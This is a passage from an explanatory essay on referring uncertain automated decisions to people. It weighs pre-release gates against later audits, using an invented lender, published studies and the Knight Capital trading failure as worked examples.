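The natural yardstick is a perfect ranking, which would refer every wrong decision before any right one. At coverage c, accuracy would then be A/c, or 100% once c is no larger than A. For the classifier with 90% accuracy, a perfect ranking at 95% coverage gives 94.7%. The gate with p = 60% reached 92.6%, about 2 points short. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace this kind of shortfall to five sources:

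- Some outcomes are unpredictable, as when a borrower falls ill after the loan.
- The model may be too simple for the task.
- The scores may put cases in the wrong order, so that likely errors rank above likely successes.
- A small test sample makes the threshold and the measured accuracy uncertain.
- Training may be imperfect, or the data may change after it.

In experiments, more capable networks came closer to the perfect ranking, and noisier labels moved them further from it. Corrupting the test images also widened the gap, as did giving a cancer detector images from a different hospital, because the classifier was now confident about cases it got wrong. A recession could have the same effect on a lender's classifier. The gate might keep referring applicants who looked doubtful in good years, while the new defaults came from people with high scores.

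A network can also learn during training which cases to refer, but the benefit may come mainly from a better-trained classifier, not from the mechanism that selects cases. *COVER* (2026), a study of automatic sleep-stage classification, cites earlier findings that this was true of two well-known networks of this type, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. A fair test would therefore compare the learned mechanism with a plain threshold on the same trained classifier, at equal coverage.

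### A model with a "to be decided" class

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that reads a text and learns to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). TBD defers the decision, either by sending the case to a person or by prompting a search for more evidence. Most of the training examples are pairs of sentences. The answer is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it does neither. For example, a report that a manager approved one new project doesn't establish whether the manager approved them all, so the answer is TBD.

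Chow's rule refers a case because the classifier is likely to get it wrong, whereas TBD is the correct answer when the evidence is missing, however good the classifier is. For the lender, an application without a payslip is TBD, while Chow's rule would refer a complete application from a borderline borrower.

On 44,597 test cases, the model chose the right label 82.6% of the time. It deferred on 14,070 cases by labelling them TBD and decided the other 30,527, a coverage of about 68%. The error counts imply that 84.0% of these decisions were right. Roughly one automatic decision in six was therefore wrong, which is far too many for most lenders. The model should have deferred on 2,872 of the cases it got wrong, and on the other 2,008 it answered YES for NO or the reverse.

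Chandrasekaran then tried a threshold that set aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence. This raised macro F1 on the remaining cases from 82.5% to 86.3%. Macro F1 balances wrong and missed uses of each label and averages the results over the three labels. Two other measures of doubt, the spread of the three probabilities and the gap between the highest two, worked almost as well. But many of the remaining cases were labelled TBD, so the model decided at most 68% of all cases automatically.

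A stricter threshold would remove more errors, though the model was confident in many of them. When the model answered YES to a case it should have deferred, its average confidence was 74%. An extra round of training on 323 hard examples left macro F1 unchanged and reduced the rate of high-confidence errors from 5.6% to 4.9%.

The study doesn't show whether learning to defer is better than applying a threshold to an ordinary classifier. Forcing the same model to answer only YES or NO cut macro F1 to 49.5%, but a drop was inevitable because TBD was the right answer in nearly a third of the cases. Chandrasekaran leaves the more useful comparison, with a separately trained two-answer model that can abstain, to future work. The sentence pairs are also very different from loan files, and Chandrasekaran doesn't claim that the results apply to other fields.

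### When the scores are not true probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the cases in which it is 80% confident. Chow's threshold assumes calibration. Suppose the lender wants to refer every case with more than a 20% chance of error and sets the threshold at 0.8. If the classifier is overconfident, and is right on only 80% of the cases it scores at 0.9, then cases scored between 0.8 and 0.9 go through without review at a higher risk than the lender chose. An underconfident classifier wastes reviewers' time on cases with less than a 20% chance of error.

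Moving the threshold to 0.9 fixes the first problem if the scores overstate confidence equally everywhere. But the classifier may be overconfident about approvals and not about refusals, in which case each needs its own threshold. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class do better. The lender might require 0.9 for an approval and 0.8 for a refusal.

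Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match the record, doesn't change which cases are referred if it keeps them in the same order. A lender that refers the 500 most doubtful files would refer the same 500 as before. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, a common method that can change the order only slightly, on images from 100 classes. The method made confidence much more accurate but left the selective-classification gap almost the same. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order.

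A lender that sets its threshold from costs needs accurate probabilities, while one that sets it from staff numbers only needs cases to be ranked well. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), researchers usually report either calibration, which measures the accuracy of the probabilities, or the trade-off between risk and coverage, which depends on the ranking, but not both. Calibration figures also depend on the method. The usual measure sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. For Chandrasekaran's model, two versions of this procedure gave average differences of 3.4 and 4.1 percentage points on the same validation data.

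The lender can check the ranking by training a second model to predict where the classifier will be wrong. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the ranking could be improved if the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does.

### The cheapest way to meet a limit on the approval gap

For the approval-gap rule, the lender can calculate the smallest loss of accuracy that any system could achieve. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study the frontier between a decision-maker's gain and fairness between groups, which is the set of decision rules that can't be improved on one without getting worse on the other. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to the chance of success, and that the threshold may differ between groups.

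The proof swaps two decisions. Suppose the lender approves one applicant and refuses another from the same group who is more likely to repay. Exchanging the two decisions leaves the group's approval rate the same and raises the lender's expected profit, so the original rule wasn't on the frontier. Under other fairness measures, which count how much a loan helps or harms the borrower, the best rule can instead approve the people least likely to repay. Other researchers have discussed this result as "cherry-picking".

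An analyst needs only the distribution of repayment chances in each group to draw the frontier. Wilms and Heitz tried about 1,000 thresholds for each of two invented groups, calculated the gain and the gap for every combination, and kept the combinations that no other beat.

In the quarter described earlier, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 245 of 500 from the other, a gap of 11 percentage points, which is one point over its limit. It could meet the limit by approving five more applicants in the second group or ten fewer in the first. If the next five applicants in the second group each have a 90% chance of repaying, and the lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, approving them loses an average of $50 each, or $250 in total. If the ten weakest approvals in the first group each have a 92% chance of repaying, refusing them gives up an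 average of $60 each, or $600 in total, so approving five more applicants in the second group is the cheaper way to comply.

A tighter limit costs the lender more per applicant. Reducing the gap to 5 points would require 30 more approvals in the second group, and if the thirtieth applicant had only an 80% chance of repaying, that loan alone would lose $600 on average. All these approvals would still improve accuracy, because most of the borrowers would repay. A lender evaluating the limit therefore has to specify whether it is measuring profit or accuracy.

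The calculation assumes that the lender can see everyone's chances before it sets the thresholds. A fairness shield has to act before the next applicant arrives, so any loss beyond the frontier comes from enforcing the limit one decision at a time. Separate thresholds may also be illegal, and removing the group from the data doesn't necessarily prevent them. Wilms and Heitz found that a trained algorithm still arrived at group-specific thresholds without that information.

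### Outcomes that nobody observed

All these estimates need repayment chances for people the lender declined, but the lender has repayment records only for people it approved. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) gives a way to estimate the frontier, and an algorithm's distance from the fairest point on it, when the outcomes are known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this work to missing outcomes in two ways.

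One way to estimate the default rate among all applicants is to reweight the approved borrowers to represent everyone who applied. Suppose 100 homeowners and 100 tenants apply. The lender approves 80 homeowners, of whom 4 default, and 20 tenants, of whom 4 default, so the default rate among approved borrowers is 8%. Each approved homeowner represents 1.25 homeowners who applied, and each approved tenant represents 5 tenants who applied. The 4 homeowner defaults therefore count as 5 and the 4 tenant defaults count as 20, which gives an estimate of 25 defaults among all 200 applicants, or 12.5%.

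The method works only if the recorded facts account for the link between approval and repayment. If an officer turned people down because of bad interviews that nobody recorded, the estimate would be biased. Every type of applicant must also have some chance of approval, so the method can't cover people above a debt limit if the gate always enforces it.

The other way makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It counts the existing algorithm as right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap in approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Liu and colleagues show how to construct such a rule when one exists. Their proof requires some known repayments and some known defaults among every type of applicant, so it doesn't cover people whom a gate always blocks either. They have not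 yet applied either method to real data.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) examined 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded about a third of them. They assumed that unfunded applicants might be more likely to default than similar funded ones, by up to a chosen multiple, and calculated how much this could change the results.

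One measure was how often a credit score ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter, which guessing would do 50% of the time. If funded and unfunded applicants were alike, the score did so 63.7% of the time. If unfunded applicants were up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the figure could be anywhere from 57.5% to 70.5%. The assumption also affected who would get a loan. If the bank funded only the safest third, replacing an ordinary score with one that allowed for up to twice the default rate would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

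The invented lender can treat its debt limit in the same way. Suppose borrowers just below the limit default 10% of the time, and the lender assumes that those above it default at between one and two times that rate. Then p is between 10% and 20%. Under these assumptions, reversing 500 approvals in 10,000 lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 points but raises profit by between $25,000 and $300,000.

### Measuring the cost in a working system

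The lender needs to measure the gate's precision in two ways. The first is the share of blocked cases in which the gate applied the written policy correctly, which reviewers can estimate by checking a sample. The second, used in the accuracy formula, is the share of blocked approvals that would have ended badly, which can be far lower. A low false-block rate doesn't guarantee high precision on either measure. If 20 of 10,000 actions were overeager, auto mode's published error rates would imply about 17 warranted blocks and 40 false ones, a precision of 30%.

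Coverage should account for every case referred to a reviewer, whether a threshold, a rule or a learned class triggered the referral. The lender also has to record how often its reviewers decide those cases correctly, since a referral that ends in a worse decision lowers accuracy.

The outcomes of blocked cases are the hardest to get. For the debt limit, the lender could use the random exemption described earlier to release 100 of the 500 blocked approvals. If 10 of them default, the lender loses about $5,000 on the trial, and the 95% confidence interval for the default rate is roughly 5% to 18%. Reversing all 500 approvals would then lower accuracy by an estimated 3.2 to 4.5 points, a range precise enough for most purposes. The lender still couldn't tell whether the limit is profitable, because the break-even default rate of 9% is inside the confidence interval.

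A lender should not run that trial on the identity rule, because a released loan may go to someone it can never find. Instead, it could randomly sample applicants blocked for unverified identity and try harder to verify them, by phone or in a branch, before paying anything. The share who turn out to be genuine gives a minimum estimate of how many honest applicants the rule turns away.

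## Whether checking first is worth more than auditing later

A gate blocks some good loans and slightly delays every application. An audit that runs the same check a month later avoids both problems, but by then the lender has paid out the money. The gate is worth having if the harm that the audit can't repair outweighs the lost loans and delays. The most direct evidence comes from Al Shehri, who applied the same checks to the same card transactions before and after release.

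### The same checks in four places

Al Shehri used 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. He trained a fraud classifier on the earliest 227,845 and tested it on the latest 56,962, because a classifier in real use also faces newer transactions than it learned from. It made 27 mistakes. To imitate data unlike the training data, he also added 100 artificial requests to the test, which he made by multiplying the values in a transaction by a fixed factor and adding noise.

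The gate's score for each output is a weighted average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Intent conformance measures whether the output is well formed, with a valid label and proper probabilities.
- Traceability measures how many of the required records are present, such as the model version and the source of the data.
- Verification averages three checks: how ordinary the transaction looks beside the training data, how confident the classifier is, and how many of the values lie within the training range.

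The gate releases an output that scores 0.72 or more and blocks one that scores 0.68 or less. It "remediates" outputs that score in between by attaching an explanation and a flag. Al Shehri searched for the weights and thresholds with the best return on the gate's cost. The search gave verification a weight of 0.90 and traceability a weight of zero, because in his simulation missing records were unrelated to errors. An output with no record of its origin can therefore pass. Al Shehri suggests a minimum weight for any check that the law requires, or a separate veto if the duty is absolute.

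When the factor was 8, the gate caught 99 of the 100 artificial requests. It caught 69 at a factor of 5, 14 at a factor of 3 and only 2 at a factor of 2. The average delay was 3.74 milliseconds. A gate like this would catch applicants very different from the lender's past customers, but probably not the gradual change in applicants at the start of a recession.

Al Shehri then compared four arrangements, with the factor at 8:

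| Arrangement | Errors found | Errors prevented | Cost of released errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 1,270 units |
| Parallel monitor that samples 10% of outputs | 10 | 0 | 1,270 units |
| Post hoc audit of every output | 104 | 0 | 1,270 units |
| Gate | 104 | 104 | 230 units |

The gate reduced the cost by 82% (the paper's abstract omits the percent sign). Nearly all of the reduction comes from the artificial requests. The totals are consistent with a cost of 10 units for each of the 27 real mistakes and 100 artificial requests. The gate caught 99 artificial requests, so only 5 of the 104 errors it found were real mistakes. With artificial requests at a factor of 2, it would have caught about 7 of the 127 and reduced the cost by about 6%. The gate blocked only 99 outputs, so at least 5 of the 104 "prevented" errors received only an explanation and a flag.

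The audit scores zero because Al Shehri counts the full cost of an error as soon as the output leaves the system, even if the audit later leads someone to reverse a payment or correct the classifier. His experiment measures how many errors these checks can find, but a lender can't use it to work out how much more a gate would save than an audit.

Some of the data used to tune the gate may also have been counted in the results. Al Shehri writes that he tuned the gate on one half of the evaluation data and reported results on the other, but the published counts add up to all 56,962 test transactions plus the 100 artificial requests.

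### When the gate pays for itself

Al Shehri also divides the harm from the errors that the gate catches by the burden of running it, which includes delay, false blocks and remediation. A ratio above 1 means the gate is worth running. The ratio was 4.52 when any output on unfamiliar data counted as an error, even if the prediction was right. When only wrong predictions counted, it was 0.51 or 0.69, depending on how he weighted the errors. The classifier was right about 89 of the 100 artificial requests, so most of the gate's blocks were false by this second measure.

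A lender can choose between these measures by looking at its policy. If the policy forbids automatic approval of applicants unlike any in the training data, approving one is a violation even if the applicant repays. The same approval is a success if the lender only cares whether borrowers repay.

The weight given to delay matters just as much. Al Shehri counts each millisecond as 0.001 units, which accounts for about 213 of the roughly 230 units that the gate cost when the ratio was 4.52. If delay counted for nothing, that ratio would be about 60, and the lowest of the three ratios would rise from 0.51 to about 1.6. A few milliseconds don't matter to someone waiting for a loan, so a lender could easily reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

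The ratio can also be high for a gate that does very little. When Al Shehri removed the check for unusual transactions, the share of artificial requests that the gate caught fell from 99% to 1%, but the ratio rose from 57.6 to 480 because the burden the gate imposed fell by an even larger factor. (The ratio started at 57.6 because the gate took only 0.028 milliseconds per request in that test.)

One gate might cost $20,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm, while another might cost $10 and prevent $1,000. The second gate has the higher ratio of harm prevented to cost, 100 compared with 5, but it saves only $990, while the first saves $80,000. Al Shehri recommends reporting the share of errors caught alongside the ratio, and setting a minimum share before tuning a gate to maximise the ratio. A lender choosing between gates would do better to compare the savings.

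### How much harm an audit can undo

Suppose a gate and an audit use the same check and find the same violations. The comparison then depends on seven quantities:

- v is the share of decisions that break the policy.
- m is the share of those violations that the check misses.
- H is the average harm from a violation that takes effect.
- u is the share of that harm that an audit can undo.
- b is the share of acceptable decisions that the gate wrongly stops.
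- c is the cost of each false block.
- d is the cost of the gate's delay, per decision.

Without any check, violations cost an average of vH per decision. The audit finds a share 1 − m of them and undoes a share u of their harm, which saves (1 − m)uvH. The gate saves all the harm from the violations it finds, (1 − m)vH, but it adds the costs of false blocks and delay. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gate is better when:

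(1 − m)(1 − u)vH > (1 − v)bc + d

Take v = 1%, m = 10%, H = $1,000, b = 0.5% and c = $50. False blocks then cost about $0.25 per decision.

| Share of harm the audit can undo | Extra harm the gate prevents, per decision | Gain after false blocks, before delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.00 | $8.75 |
| 50% | $4.50 | $4.25 |
| 90% | $0.90 | $0.65 |
| 99% | $0.09 | −$0.16 |

On these figures, the gate is better unless the audit can undo more than about 97% of the harm. The result also depends on how common violations are. If half the harm is reversible, the gate loses money when fewer than about one in 1,800 decisions break the policy. At that point it makes ten false blocks for every correct one, so its precision is about 9%.

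For the lender's identity rule, a gate is clearly worth more than an audit. Suppose 0.2% of approvals go to people with false identities, each such approval costs the lender $10,000, and an audit recovers 5% of the money. With m still at 10%, the gate saves about $17 more per decision than the audit. Even if the gate wrongly stops 2% of honest applicants, at $50 each, those false blocks cost only about $1 per decision.

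The benefits and costs of checking first are much closer for the debt limit. If a tenth of borrowers above the limit default, the lender loses an average of only $50 on each such loan, using the earlier figures of a $5,000 loss per default and a $500 gain per repaid loan. Suppose again that 0.2% of decisions break the rule, the gate catches all of them, and the audit can undo half the harm. The gate then prevents about five cents more harm per decision than the audit. That gain would disappear if incorrect income data led the gate to block just 0.1% of acceptable applications.

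The formula leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of auditing. Undoing harm takes staff time, and auditors make false findings too, though a reviewer can dismiss those before anyone acts on them. Auditing can also deter violations, and a single audit finding can prevent later violations, although someone who read a gate's log could reach the same finding.

A more serious limit is that the formula uses averages. A lender may be right to pay more than the average saving for a gate that prevents a loss large enough to bankrupt it. The risk of such a loss rises with the rate of decisions, because a fault that repeats a thousand times a second can do enormous damage before an audit begins.

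### Checks before share orders

US regulations have required gates in share trading since 2011. Brokers used to let some customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them, a practice called "naked" access. By one estimate, it made up 38% of daily US share trading. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), decided that checking afterwards was too slow. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

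The resulting rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate another order. The broker must review these checks at least once a year and, with narrow exceptions, must control them itself.

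One commenter on the draft rule asked the SEC to count only completed trades towards the limits, which would have let a broker wait until it had exceeded a limit before acting. The SEC refused and required brokers to count orders as they enter them, though a broker may discount orders that are unlikely to lead to a trade. The SEC didn't require every check to happen in advance. Brokers must send trade reports to their surveillance staff immediately, but those staff can look for fraud and market manipulation later. This division is sensible because a size limit applies to a single order, while manipulation may only show up as a pattern across many trades.

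The SEC accepted that the checks would slow trading and might reduce its volume, but didn't estimate the cost of those effects. It estimated that the technology would cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $70 million to set up and $65 million a year to maintain. Some firms thought this far too low and predicted costs of $1 million or more a year per firm. The SEC replied that most brokers already had suitable controls and would spend much less.

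### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, broke this rule on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight was updating its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function, which new orders accidentally activated. The function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

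While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and made 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. Knight had no adequate check on the orders that came out, such as comparing them with the orders that had gone in.

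Knight's main monitoring tool worked only after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the tool couldn't stop orders, raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could halt trading. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

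Knight's staff also made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function then started on those as well. The lender could make the same kind of mistake if it tried to repair a faulty classifier while payments continued. A gate that can stop all payments gives staff time to find the cause.

By the SEC's estimates, Knight lost about as much as the whole industry would spend on technology for the rule in its first six years. If every broker spent $1 million a year, the industry would spend three times Knight's loss annually. We can't tell from this case whether the rule is worth its cost, because nobody knows how many similar losses the rule's gates have prevented. But the case shows how quickly harm can grow when software acts faster than people can respond. A bank that lets a classifier release thousands of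 payments a minute has the same problem, although Knight's router wasn't a classifier.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate's owner has to decide in advance what happens if it stops working. In an argument for gates on AI systems, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, warns that a gate becomes a new point of failure if nobody has decided this. In Al Shehri's simulation, a gate that was down 5% of the time released 2,863 unchecked outputs when it failed open, and the ratio of errors caught to cost fell only from 4.52 to 4.29. When it failed closed, it denied 2,855 correct outputs and the ratio dropped to 0.34. Failing closed did much worse because errors were rare, so an unchecked output carried an average error cost of only about 0.02 units, compared with 1 unit for each wrongful denial.

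The lender could also hold approvals until the gate is working again. This is a long delay, so the formula above still applies. In the example where an audit can undo half the harm, holding decisions is worthwhile if the wait costs less than $4.25 per decision. An hour's wait for a loan probably costs less than that. A bank that can't hold card payments might let small ones through and audit them later.

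Heavy traffic can have a similar effect to an outage. When Al Shehri sent 64 requests at once to his two-core server, the median delay rose from about 4 to 103 milliseconds, and one request in a hundred took 838 milliseconds or more. A lender that planned around the 3.74-millisecond average would be unprepared. It could add servers or reduce the work per case with a quick first check, as auto mode does.

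Other failures are harder to notice because the gate keeps running. If the check for unusual transactions crashed and the gate carried on without it, the gate would catch 1% of the severe artificial requests instead of 99%, and nearly everything would appear normal. A lender should therefore regularly test the gate with known violations and treat a missed one as an outage.

Settings can also go out of date. Al Shehri first tuned his gate on a sample of 20,000 transactions. When he applied those settings to the full data, the gate flagged about 2,825 requests and interception fell to 40%. He blames stale calibration, but retuning produced almost identical settings. Either small changes near the thresholds make a large difference, or something else in the set-up had changed too.

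Brokers have comparable problems with the controls required by Rule 15c3-5, which can be running and still miss orders they are meant to stop. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists failings found in inspections. Some firms set limits that made no sense for their business, or had no adequate procedure to ensure that temporary increases were reversed. Others left certain types of order out of the price checks, or relied on another company's controls without understanding how they worked.

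A gate also depends on facts from other components. At Knight, one part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Al Shehri's gate checks that a record of the model version is present and in the right format, but not that it is true. He proposes that the component that creates each record should sign it, so that the gate can detect a forgery. The gate could also recompute the classifier's confidence instead of trusting the reported figure, though this would mean running the model twice. He tested neither remedy, and neither would help with an honest error at the source, such as a payslip entered incorrectly. FINRA recommends a fallback for missing data, such as using the last sale price if the current quote is unavailable.

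### The comparison that is still missing

Gates and audits also affect each other, which makes them difficult to compare. A gate can only stop violations that somebody thought to check for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working system of language-model agents, reviews 15 incidents. The system's existing audit would not have fully caught any of them in advance, in 12 cases because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. Guards added after the incidents would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. The team was judging its own system, so the 13 may be too high, but the pattern is plausible. Knight missed a similar chance to learn from an incident. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

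A fair comparison would run a gate and an audit on similar decisions and count the harm that remained after all repairs. Al Shehri's experiment used the same checks at both points but did not include repairs. Knight's losses were real, but there is no second firm with the same fault and a working gate to compare it with. Neither case provides a value for u, the share of harm an audit can undo, and under the formula the choice can depend on u.

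The invented lender could measure u for its debt limit by randomly assigning half its applications to a gate and half to a monthly audit for a year, with the same rule and data. In the audited half, staff would try to repair each violation, for example by offering easier terms. The lender would then compare the remaining losses, the good loans lost to false blocks, the delays and the staff time. Each half would need its own copy of the software. Otherwise, fixing a fault found by the audit would remove it from both halves and make the gate look more effective than it is.

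With 50,000 applications a year and violations in 0.2% of them, each half would contain only about 50 violations. Fifty would be enough to reveal a large difference in how much harm staff could undo, but far too few to measure the risk of a rare disaster like Knight's. The lender would also have to follow the loans well beyond the first year, because borrowers can take years to default.
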